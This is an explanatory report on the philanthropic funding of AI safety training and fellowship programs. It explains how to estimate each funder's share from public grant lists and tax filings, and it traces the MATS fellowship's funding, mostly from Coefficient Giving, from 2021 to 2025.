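# Who funds AI safety training and fellowship programs: what the public grant records show

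## Which programs and funders are involved, and what do the funders publish?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Many people enter the field through a training program, which may be an online course of a few weeks, a programming bootcamp or a paid research fellowship with a mentor. Philanthropic grants fund most of the cost of these programs, and four of the funders have published lists of their grants. This report covers who pays for the training and what share each funder pays.

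Readers can use the funders' grant lists to add up what each funder awarded to a program and to compare the totals. The lists do not show what the program spent, so its budget has to come from another source. They also leave out grants that the funders kept private, company sponsorship, free computing time and the hours that mentors volunteer. Each entry records an award, and some awards depend on conditions that the recipient may never meet.

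### The programs

Introductory courses teach newcomers the main arguments and technical ideas. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, which runs its courses online. Most of the money pays for staff to write the material and lead discussions, though courses that want full-time students may pay the students too. The ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week course in machine learning and safety held in 2022, had a grant of up to $490,000 for up to 100 students, or about $4,900 a place.

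Technical bootcamps such as ARENA in London run a few weeks of in-person programming exercises on machine learning. They need instructors, computing time and a venue, as well as travel and housing for participants.

Research fellowships last longer and have more expenses. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, earlier SERI MATS) pairs aspiring researchers with established ones. Such a program has to cover stipends, offices, computing and its own staff, and often housing. Policy fellowships, such as those of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), support people working on law, regulation or strategy. Their main costs are stipends and staff, and they spend little on computing.

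Some grants fit more than one of these categories. The London Initiative for Safe AI is a shared office for safety researchers and training programs, and a $1.6 million general support grant in 2025 helped everyone who worked there. The public entry does not break that sum down by program.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest of the four. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving writes that for most of its time under the old name, its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The new name reflects the arrival of other donors. When it announced the change,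 Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion so far, and that other donors had given over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the outside money went mostly to global health, so Good Ventures is probably still the main source for AI safety grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made mostly small grants, many to individuals. It opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and closed in 2026. EA Funds reports that the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, so the average was a little over $40,000. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, EA Funds gives several reasons for the closure: the managers had other work they valued more, unusual grants caused legal trouble for the host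 charity, and other funders had begun making many similar grants. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund's scope still includes training, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, but the managers argue there that the field has plenty of courses and fellowships and too few organizations to employ their graduates.

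The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It organizes applications and evaluations, and wealthy donors decide what to give. SFF says it started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Tallinn has remained the main donor. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a forum notice, names the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as a second donor in that year's autumn round, and Moskovitz appears beside Tallinn in many 2026 entries.

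SFF sets its grant amounts through the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"). The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how it worked that year. Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, each entered a curve for every application, showing how much good they expected from each further dollar. They then discussed the applications and revised their curves. Tallinn drew curves showing how much he wanted to defer to each Recommender as the sums grew. Software combined the two sets of curves into proposed amounts, which Tallinn could adjust. The Recommenders worked in three groups, and the published figures show which groups' recommendations led to each award. Tallinn funded both MATS and AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams of newcomers take on research projects, but the $289,000 for MATS came entirely from the Main Track's recommendations and the $200,000 for AI Safety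 Camp entirely from the Freedom Track's.

The fourth funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. At launch, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

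People commonly link three of these funders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The LTFF belonged to the movement's central charity, and Coefficient Giving has long funded the movement's organizations. The Future Fund listed effective altruism among its areas of interest, and its team included Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. SFF has a looser link, because it supports many of the same groups but its awards follow the priorities of Tallinn and the other donors. Its 2026 list also includes $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family.

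### The databases

Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy kept one central database that listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Filtering it by "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would have missed some AI safety grants. For example, a $77,000 grant to AI Safety Argentina for research scholarships and the grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI were both listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

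Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has its own grant list, so a search for training grants has to cover more than one. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving estimates that the lists include "the vast majority" of its grants and that entries usually appear within a few months. It leaves out a few grants because publishing them could endanger a recipient or undermine the work, sometimes waits for the recipient to announce a grant first, and combines some similar grants into one entry. From 2012 to mid-2025, it also wrote a short summary page for most grants, so the purpose of an older grant is easier to check than that of a recent one. Each fund's page names the donors who have agreed to be listed. The Good Ventures foundation separately lists the grants it pays on its own site.

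The LTFF's database has plainer entries, which at launch gave the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short project summary. They don't name donors because the fund pooled its money. The database replaced long payout reports in which the managers explained their decisions, and those reports are still the better source where they exist. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022 and describes the program, which was then eight weeks long. The list is incomplete because 52 recipients, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked for no public report. Their grants were about 11 percent of the $13.0 million the managers recommended in those sixteen months. The fund paid out $12.16 million in the same period, so the total depends on whether one counts recommendations or payments.

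SFF's table is the most useful of the four for tracing money to a person. It is a single page with columns for the round, donor, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. It gives no exact dates and may not yet include the newest recommendations. When two donors share an entry, their amounts appear side by side. The 2026 entry for AI Safety Camp, for example, names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz and gives "$90,000 +$28,000‡ and $137,000". If the amounts follow the order of the names, the entry shows $118,000 from Tallinn, $28,000 of it conditional, and $137,000 from Moskovitz, whose foundation also funds Coefficient Giving.

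The Future Fund's grant list survives only in archived copies of its website, which may differ depending on when they were saved. In a comment under the fund's launch post, a reader pointed out that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August 2022, was later no longer on the page. The same reader found a grant that appeared in the full list but under neither of the headings that should have covered it, so searching by heading can miss grants.

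*EA Grants Database* merges these sources into one searchable site, using a script that copies the funders' own data. Soon after it launched, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's pages had newer ones, and the developer fixed the fault. Such a site is a quick way to find a grant, but the amount still needs checking against the funder's page.

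### Four terms in the entries

AI Safety Camp's 2025 entry lists a $200,000 award from Tallinn, with Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity. Ashgro is the program's *fiscal sponsor*, a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project with no legal body of its own. This arrangement is one reason the lists are hard to read, since a search by receiving charity alone would mix AI Safety Camp's money with that of Ashgro's other projects. According to *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019), SFF could at that time give only to charities, so a project without that status had to find one to sponsor it.

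Of the $200,000, $90,000 was unconditional. The other $110,000 was a *matching pledge*, money promised on condition that the recipient raises outside funds. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to draw in other donors, and the matching rates vary. The entry does not include the camp's rate. If Tallinn gave one dollar for each outside dollar, the camp would have to raise $110,000 to collect the full pledge; if he gave three, it would have to raise about $37,000. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, or 28 percent, but the share was far higher for some programs. PIBBSS, a research fellowship now called Principles of Intelligence, had a recommendation of $1,014,000, but $994,000 of that was a matching pledge and only $20,000 was unconditional.

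*General support* is money that a recipient may spend on any part of its work. GovAI's 2025 award from Tallinn, $60,000 plus a matching pledge of $696,000, was general support. GovAI runs fellowships and also employs its own researchers, and the entry doesn't show how much went to each. This is much less of a problem for an organization that does little besides training, such as MATS.

A *regranter* is a person or organization that gives away money received from another funder. In its June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund reported that it had given more than 100 people regranting budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. These regranters proposed grants, and the fund's staff checked the proposals, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. A regranter chose ML Safety Scholars for its $490,000 grant, and the FTX Foundation's donors supplied the money.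 The LTFF also acted as a regranter in 2022, when about 45 percent of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. An LTFF grant from that year, such as the $316,000 for SERI MATS, may therefore include some of Open Philanthropy's money.

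## How can grant records be turned into a share of a program's budget?

The same grant lists can give two different percentages. The *recorded share* is the percentage of a program's publicly recorded funding that came from one funder. The *budget share* is that funder's money as a percentage of what the program spent.

Recorded share = the funder's grants to the program ÷ all grants to the program in public records

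Budget share = the funder's grants for a period ÷ the program's spending in that period

The recorded share is easier to work out, but it is too high for a listed funder whenever money from other sources is missing from the records. Suppose a funder gave a program $600,000 and the lists show $800,000 in total, so the funder's recorded share is 75 percent. If the program also received $400,000 in course fees and private gifts from others, its income was $1.2 million and the funder supplied only half of it. If R is the total of recorded grants and M is the missing income, the recorded share is too high by a factor of (R + M) ÷ R, which is 1.5 here. If the missing money came from the same funder, for instance through a grant it kept private, the recorded share is too low.

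The budget share avoids this problem because a program's spending includes costs that unlisted donors covered. It takes more work, though, because someone has to find the spending figure and then count only the part of the grants meant for the same period.

### Finding all the grants

The first step is to list every name the program has used and every charity that has held its money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, GovAI first appears in 2021 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) as the receiving charity. Later entries list the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the Effective Ventures Foundation, and by 2025 GovAI's own charity. AI Safety Camp moved from Rethink Charity to Ashgro, and MATS appears in the table under four names and two receiving charities. PIBBSS is harder to trace. A Czech organization, Epistea,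 received its 2023 grant, and PIBBSS later set up its own charity, Principles of Intelligence. By 2026 that charity was also receiving grants for other projects, including a journal, so a search for its name now also returns grants that weren't for the fellowship.

The next step is to match rows to the program by reading the recipient, the receiving charity and the purpose together. Open Philanthropy listed $1,008,127 for the second MATS cohort as a grant to BERI, and MATS appears only in the description. That entry also combines three grants. Some rows stay doubtful. SFF's 2021 list has $333,000 from Tallinn for a collaboration between BERI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the group that worked with BERI on the early MATS cohorts, but MATS doesn't appear in the purpose column. A row like that belongs only in a high estimate.

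One grant can also appear under two funders' names. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the organization usually recommends a grant and another body pays it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. Anyone who combines Coefficient Giving's list with Good Ventures' list or with tax filings has to remove the duplicates.

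Repeats within a single list are harder to judge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list for 2024 includes two identical rows, each showing $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros's work on computer chip hardware. They may be two payments or a copying mistake. Totals can overlap too. SFF reported $21.29 million for one round, but $9.62 million of that was for grants that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended. Adding Lightspeed's grants to SFF's total would count them twice.

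The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes *speculation grants*, early awards to applicants before a round ends. According to SFF's 2025 announcement, these normally count toward the final award, so AI Safety Camp's $20,000 speculation grant was part of its $200,000. If the early award is larger than the final recommendation, the applicant gets the larger amount. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had an early award of $433,911 and a final recommendation of $289,000, but SFF's full table shows only the smaller number.

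### Working out the money for one year

A multi-year grant has to be spread over its term. If a grant runs for 24 months and the budget period covers 12 of them, half the grant belongs to that period. This assumes the program spends the money evenly, which a growing program probably doesn't.

A grant's term is often hard to find because the public lists give only one date for each grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the award documents give a start date, by default the day the last party signs, and most also give an end date, which recipients can ask to extend. If nobody has published the term, the time until the funder's next grant for the same work is a reasonable guess.

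Coefficient Giving lists its grants in dollars but prefers to pay recipients in their local currency. The simplest approach is to convert the listed amount to the program's own currency at the exchange rate from the time of the grant, then compare it with the program's spending. Longterm Wiki's *Cordaid — Dutch Aid Advocacy* reproduces an Open Philanthropy entry for a grant of €49,995, or about $54,495 at the time, which is $1.09 per euro. The Dutch charity had €49,995 to spend, even if the exchange rate later changed.

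Conditional pledges need a separate column. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes how a recipient collects one. The recipient raises money from outside donors before a deadline, sends SFF proof after each quarter, and receives matching money at a rate it chose when it applied. It can collect part of a pledge if that quarter's matching money is at least $10,000. The pledges are not legally binding.

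The matching rate determines how much outside money a program must raise to collect its full pledge. AI Safety Camp chose one dollar for each outside dollar, so it had to raise only as much as the pledge itself by March 31, 2026. GovAI chose 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise $2,784,000 by September 30, 2026, to collect all of its $696,000. Both deadlines have passed, but SFF's table shows only the amounts pledged. The outside money can come from a foundation such as Coefficient Giving, but not from Tallinn, who made the pledges, or from a body he funds.

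It is easy to mistake a pledge for cash or to count it twice. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Flourishing Future Foundation (FFF)* lists the amount as $300,000, but a note further down shows that only $30,000 was unconditional. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 total already includes a $110,000 pledge, so adding the pledge again would give $310,000.

### Finding what the program spent

Most sizeable US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the public can read most of it. One part sorts spending into as many as 26 kinds of cost and splits it between programs, management and fundraising, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Another part gives the expenses of each main program, which the IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts III) Instructions* (2008) requires charities to report. A charity with a fellowship and a research team may therefore show what the fellowship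 cost, unless it reports the two as one program. ProPublica offers digitized data from returns that the IRS processed in 2012 or later, though corrected returns may be missing.

A program inside a fiscal sponsor doesn't file its own return, and the sponsor's return combines many projects. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* also tells charities to count donated property as a contribution but not donated services or volunteers' time, so the reported budget leaves out mentors' unpaid hours.

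It's tempting to divide by revenue instead, since it is in the same return, but revenue can be far from spending in any one year. Under the US accounting rules that KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants* sets out, a charity records an unconditional gift at once and a conditional gift when it meets the conditions. A two-year grant can therefore land entirely in the first year's revenue. Impala's *MATS Research Inc*, a summary of the organization's 2024 return, gives revenue of $6.3 million and expenses of $2.9 million. The largest grant was over $4 million, which is at least 63 percent of the revenue and more than the whole year's spending. (Impala also reports that no funder supplied half the revenue, which is hard to square with those numbers.)

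Charities report large contributors to the IRS on Schedule B of Form 990, but the public copies leave out the donors' names, which would settle many of these questions. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the usual reporting threshold at $5,000, but many publicly supported charities list only donors who gave more than 2 percent of contributions, if that is higher. A charity of that kind with $700,000 in contributions would list only donors who gave more than $14,000.

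Federal law does not let the IRS disclose donors' names, except for donors to private foundations, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* also lists an exception for political organizations. Gift amounts are public unless they would identify the donor, so a reader can sometimes match an unnamed gift on Schedule B to an entry in a grant list.

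Grantmaking charities also name their recipients in their own tax returns. Impala lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, BERI and Founders Pledge as having paid MATS in 2024, and it probably got the names from those returns. But the Silicon Valley Community Foundation holds money for many donors, so its name alone doesn't show whose money MATS received.

British programs file different documents. Charities in England and Wales, apart from the smallest, send yearly accounts to the Charity Commission, which publishes them. The notes often name funders who gave money for a particular purpose, so these accounts can reveal more about donors than a Form 990. A program that is an ordinary company files with Companies House instead, and small companies have been able to leave the profit and loss account out of the public copy. The public copy then shows what the company owned and owed at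 the end of the year, but not what it spent. Both kinds of accounts may appear nine or ten months after the year ends.

For a sponsored program, the only source of budget figures is often the program's own statements, such as annual reports and fundraising posts. These may also give the cost of a single cohort, which no official filing does. But many of the figures are plans made before the money was spent, and programs differ on whether they include housing, computing or the sponsor's fee.

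### Errors that careful matching won't remove

The date in a grant list is usually closer to the decision than to the payment. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits and 76 for foreign universities, so a grant to a British charity approved in December would probably be paid the next year. Over 99.5 percent of the grants it approves have ultimately received funding. Grants on the other lists are less certain to be paid. EA Funds' *Grants Database* describes its entries as grants that the funds "have recommended", and the LTFF paid out about 6 percent less than it recommended in the months that Bergal and colleagues covered. SFF warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants.

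Funders also change amounts after they publish them. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in its $1,008,127 entry for MATS in January 2023, according to a note that gives neither the earlier figure nor a reason. SFF's two pages for 2025 both list a total of $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, an AI safety group, but the announcement lists $928,000 of it as conditional and the full table lists $1,123,000. The only remedy is to record the date one read the entry.

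General support is a bigger problem because further checking can't show what it paid for. Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year, including $1 million on a fellowship, and a funder gives it $800,000 in general support. The usual solution is to divide the grant in proportion to spending, so $200,000 counts toward the fellowship. That is 20 percent of the fellowship's budget, the same as the funder's share of the whole institute's budget, so the calculation adds no information about the fellowship. The grant could have paid for as much as 80 percent of the fellowship if the institute had other money for its research, or none of it if the fellowship had its own donors.

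Grants to trainees cause a different kind of error. In the third quarter of 2023, the LTFF made at least five grants, totaling $134,160, to people continuing research from SERI MATS. A keyword search finds these grants because their project descriptions mention the program, but the money went to the researchers, not to MATS. Counting it in the LTFF's grants but not in the program's spending would make the LTFF's share too high. An analyst can leave such grants out or add them to both figures, but adding them gives the LTFF's share of the cost of training people, not of the program's budget.

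### An invented example

The Larkfield Fellowship is a fictional example with made-up numbers. It spent $950,000 in 2025, according to its annual report, not counting the 10 percent that its fiscal sponsor takes from every grant and gift. Funder A awarded it a two-year grant of $1,000,000 that began on January 1, 2025. Funder A also pledged up to $150,000 to match outside gifts, dollar for dollar. Funder B gave $120,000 for 2025, but this doesn't count toward the match because it was paid before Funder A announced the pledge. The fellowship's website lists $50,000 in outside gifts since the announcement, but not when they arrived.

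The central estimate puts half of the two-year grant in 2025 and assumes that the $50,000 in gifts brought in $50,000 of matching money that year. The low estimate assumes that the fellowship was still growing and used only 40 percent of the grant in its first year, and that the gifts came in the last quarter, so the matching money did not arrive until 2026. The high estimate assumes that the fellowship spent 60 percent of the grant in 2025, on start-up costs and other expenses, and received enough outside gifts to collect the whole matching pledge that year.

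| Funder A's money in 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the two-year grant | $400,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| From the pledge | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Total before the sponsor's fee | $400,000 | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| Total after the 10 percent fee | $360,000 | $495,000 | $675,000 |
| Share of the $950,000 spent | 38% | 52% | 71% |

The range is wide even though every award in the example is public. The low column assumes that every uncertain fact lowers the estimate, and the high column assumes that every one raises it, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. Better information would narrow it. For example, if the fellowship published the dates of its outside gifts, a reader could tell whether the first $50,000 of matching money belonged in 2025.

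Shortcuts give higher numbers. Dividing everything Funder A promised, $1,150,000, by one year's spending gives 121 percent. Ignoring the sponsor's fee raises the central estimate from 52 to 58 percent, because the grants then include the fee and the spending does not. Adding up the awards gives a recorded share of 91 percent, which falls only to 82 percent after spreading the grant and counting just $50,000 of the pledge. The gap between 82 and 52 percent comes from money missing from the grant lists. In the central case, Funder A, Funder B and the outside gifts together supplied $648,000 after fees, so the fellowship must have found the other $302,000 elsewhere, perhaps from savings, company sponsors or donors who publish nothing.

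## Who has paid for the MATS research fellowship?

Coefficient Giving gave $37.7 million of the $40.2 million (about 94 percent) that public records show going to MATS from its first cohort in late 2021 to the end of 2025. Jaan Tallinn gave $1.4 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $0.3 million, and a few smaller donors gave the remaining $0.8 million.

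The grants for MATS are listed under four recipients' names, all of which must be searched to find the total. MATS had no charity of its own for its first two years, so three other organizations received money for it, sometimes two of them for the same cohort.

### How the money reached MATS

MATS began as a joint project of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and BERI received the program's first grant. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists $195,000, in three parts, for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems with a mentor. The entry is undated, but Open Philanthropy's page for an April 2022 grant mentions earlier support in November 2021, which appears to be this grant. BERI then received $1,008,127 for the second cohort and $2,047,268 for the third, according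 to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*.

Open Philanthropy funded the London program through Conjecture, an AI safety company. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* lists $457,380 in October 2022 for office space and operations support, so that a cohort that began in Berkeley could continue in London. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* lists another $245,000 for the third cohort's London extension. Later in 2023, Tallinn gave $97,000 to MATS London Ltd, MATS's own British company, with BERI as the receiving charity.

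AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people start careers in the field, became a recipient in November 2022. After that, Coefficient Giving usually split a cohort's money between two recipients. For the third cohort, AI Safety Support received $1,538,000 (Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*) and BERI received $2,047,268. For the fourth, Open Philanthropy lists $1,240,840 for AI Safety Support and, on a separate page, $428,942 for BERI. Each page mentions the other grant, so the two aren't duplicates. The grants have different focus areas, so a search limited to one area would miss one of them.

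Open Philanthropy gave money to the same two charities in November 2023. AI Safety Support received $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 cohort, and BERI received $2,641,368, probably for the same cohort, though the entry doesn't list one.

By then MATS was setting up its own charity, MATS Research, which began receiving money in January 2024. Coefficient Giving still funded the program through AI Safety Support in May 2024, awarding it $2,381,609 for the sixth and seventh cohorts, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. A month later, Coefficient Giving awarded MATS Research $3,382,029 for the same two cohorts, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

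By the end of 2024, Coefficient Giving had awarded $17.7 million for MATS. AI Safety Support received $6.6 million of it, BERI $6.3 million, MATS Research $4.0 million and Conjecture $0.7 million. A search for grants to MATS Research alone would have found 23 percent of the total.

### The grants, in order

The table lists the grants that can be matched to MATS.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Cohort or purpose |
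|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Coefficient Giving | BERI | $195,000 | First |
| Apr 2022 | Coefficient Giving | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second |
| Jun 2022 | LTFF | SERI MATS (legal recipient unclear) | $316,000 | Probably second |
| Oct 2022 | Coefficient Giving | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension, probably of the second |
| Nov 2022 | Coefficient Giving | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third |
| Nov 2022 | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third |
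| Apr 2023 | Coefficient Giving | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third |
| Jun 2023 | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth |
| Jun 2023 | Coefficient Giving | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth |
| Late 2023 | SFF (Tallinn) | BERI | $345,000 | General support |
| Late 2023 | SFF (Tallinn) | BERI | $97,000 | MATS London |
| Nov 2023 | Coefficient Giving | BERI | $2,641,368 | Probably winter 2023–24 |
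| Nov 2023 | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 |
| 2024 | SFF (Tallinn) | MATS Research | $639,000 | General support |
| May 2024 | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh |
| Jun 2024 | Coefficient Giving | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh |
| Oct 2024 | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Program extension |
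| Dec 2024 | Coefficient Giving | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects, winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | Coefficient Giving | MATS Research | $23,648,000 (second-hand figure) | Two years of the program |
| 2025 | SFF (Tallinn) | MATS Research | $289,000 | General support |

Some of these rows are less certain than they look. The LTFF's $316,000 comes from the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, but another of the fund's pages gives $300,000. The payout report is more specific, since it also gives the month. Coefficient Giving's share for 2022 rounds to 94 percent with either figure.

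Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists a $660,000 award from Coefficient Giving for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Coefficient Giving's pair of 2025 grants, totaling $2,321,550, was for research by the same cohort. That total could include the earlier $660,000, though the separate dates suggest that it doesn't.

The table leaves out the doubtful 2021 grants for BERI's collaboration with the Stanford group, which were $333,000 from Tallinn and $14,000 from Jed McCaleb. Counting all of that money as MATS funding would lower Coefficient Giving's share for 2021 from 100 percent to 36 percent, but its share for the whole period only from 94 percent to 93 percent.

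The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list has no entry for MATS.

### What arrived in 2025

Coefficient Giving's largest award to MATS is also the hardest to confirm. Second-hand listings give it as $23,648,000 over two years, awarded in May 2025. The best support for that number is MATS's *Financial Transparency*, which lists the donations MATS Research has received since it became independent. It shows a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on July 23, 2025. This payment is $20 less than half of the reported award.

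The payments on this list match two of Coefficient Giving's awards, which is good reason to trust them. Coefficient Giving awarded $3,382,029 in June 2024 as two grants, and MATS lists payments of $3,000,000 that June and $382,029 in November, which add up to the award. The $660,000 award from December 2024 also appears in full. For 2026, however, the list has a heading for donated computing but none for cash, so it doesn't show whether MATS has received the second half of the large grant.

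Coefficient Giving paid MATS another $8,187,730 in 2025, in three payments, two in May and one in September. The two grants totaling $2,321,550 could account for some of this, but at least $5,866,180 has no matching row in the table. Late, combined or unpublished entries could explain the difference. The payments are therefore a better guide to MATS's 2025 funding than the published awards.

MATS received Coefficient Giving's money from three payers in 2025: $11.8 million through the National Philanthropic Trust, $4.6 million from the Good Ventures Foundation and $3.6 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF's $289,000 also came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

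### Coefficient Giving's share, year by year

The next table gives Coefficient Giving's recorded share for each year, using awards up to 2024 and payments received in 2025.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | LTFF | Other named donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $195,000 | – | – | – | 100% |
| 2022 | $5,050,775 | – | $316,000 | – | 94% |
| 2023 | $5,288,781 | $442,000 | – | – | 92% |
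| 2024 | $7,133,205 | $639,000 | – | $706,365 | 84% |
| 2025 | $20,011,710 | $289,000 | – | $140,694 | 98% |
| Total | $37,679,471 | $1,370,000 | $316,000 | $847,059 | 94% |

The share is 89 percent for the years up to 2024. The overall share rises from 94 to 95 percent when counting the whole two-year grant in 2025, along with the other payments that year.

The dip in 2024 probably comes more from better records than from a change in funding. That was the first year for which MATS published its donors, so smaller gifts from earlier years may be missing. Excluding the "other named donors" column, the share for 2024 is 92 percent, the same as for 2023.

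Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs and others give, gave $584,000 of the money in that column. The rest came from the Foresight Institute ($70,000), the Cooperative AI Foundation ($68,294), Schwab Charitable ($50,000), Vanguard Charitable ($44,000), the funding platform Manifund ($18,765) and an individual, Tanmay Khattar ($12,000). Schwab Charitable and Vanguard Charitable manage giving accounts for individual donors, so the list doesn't show who decided on those two gifts. MATS also received computing credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which it values at $255,000 in total. The table leaves them out because they weren't cash.

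Some sources give a much larger figure for Manifund, $290,193. It might include money from before 2024 or grants to people connected with MATS. Even if MATS received all of it, Coefficient Giving's overall share would fall by less than one percentage point.

The table also excludes $1,950,000 that BERI sent to MATS Research in 2024 and early 2025. BERI had been MATS's fiscal sponsor, so this was probably unspent money from grants already counted in the table.

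The $639,000 from SFF in 2024 may involve double counting as well. Siviq, a site that republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, gives MATS Research's 2024 revenue as $6,308,393. The donations on MATS's own list for that year add up to $6,248,394. Adding the $60,000 MATS was owed at the end of the year brings the total to within a dollar of the reported revenue, without the $639,000. SFF isn't on the 2024 list, and the only SFF money on the 2025 list is the $289,000 from the following round.

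Tallinn's money may have arrived under another payer's name. The closest match is Founders Pledge, which paid $584,000 on December 27, 2024, but that is $55,000 less than the SFF award. On their tax returns, charities have to calculate how much of their support came from large private donors, counting only the part of each donor's gifts above 2 percent of total contributions. MATS Research reported $457,832, which is exactly $584,000 minus 2 percent of its total contributions. So whoever prepared the return seems to have treated the Founders Pledge payment as one private donor's gift. That donor could be Tallinn or many other people. If the Founders Pledge payment and the SFF award are the same money, Coefficient Giving's share for 2024 was about 90 percent instead of 84.

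MATS became more dependent on its main funder, Coefficient Giving, in 2025. Coefficient Giving's payments to MATS Research rose from $4.0 million in 2024 to $20.0 million in 2025. The cash MATS received from everyone else, excluding BERI's transfers, fell from about $706,000 to $430,000.

### What share of the spending did Coefficient Giving cover?

MATS Research spent $2,926,442 in 2024, according to Siviq. Coefficient Giving paid it $4,042,029 that year, or 138 percent of its spending. The payments exceeded spending because of timing. The last $660,000 arrived on December 30, and MATS Research ended the year with $3.4 million in net assets, of which donors had restricted $2.9 million to particular uses or later periods.

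A better estimate includes only the money that arrived early enough to be spent. Before late December, MATS Research had received $3,382,029 from Coefficient Giving, $1,500,000 from BERI and $122,365 from smaller donors, or about $5.0 million. BERI's part has to be traced to its original donors. Funders last gave BERI money for MATS in the second half of 2023, when Coefficient Giving supplied $2,641,368 and Tallinn $442,000. If BERI passed on their money in the same proportions, 86 percent of its $1,500,000 came from Coefficient Giving.

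On that assumption, Coefficient Giving supplied 93 percent of the $5.0 million. It covered the same share of the year's spending if MATS Research drew on each source of money in proportion to its size. The lowest reasonable figure for its share of spending is 81 percent, which assumes that BERI passed on all $442,000 from Tallinn and that MATS Research spent every other donor's money first. The highest is 100 percent, because Coefficient Giving's money alone was enough to cover the spending.

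This is higher than the recorded share of 84 percent for the same year, mainly because the recorded share counts two amounts that probably didn't pay for the program in 2024. Founders Pledge's $584,000 arrived four days before the year ended, and SFF's $639,000 either came under another name or didn't arrive that year.

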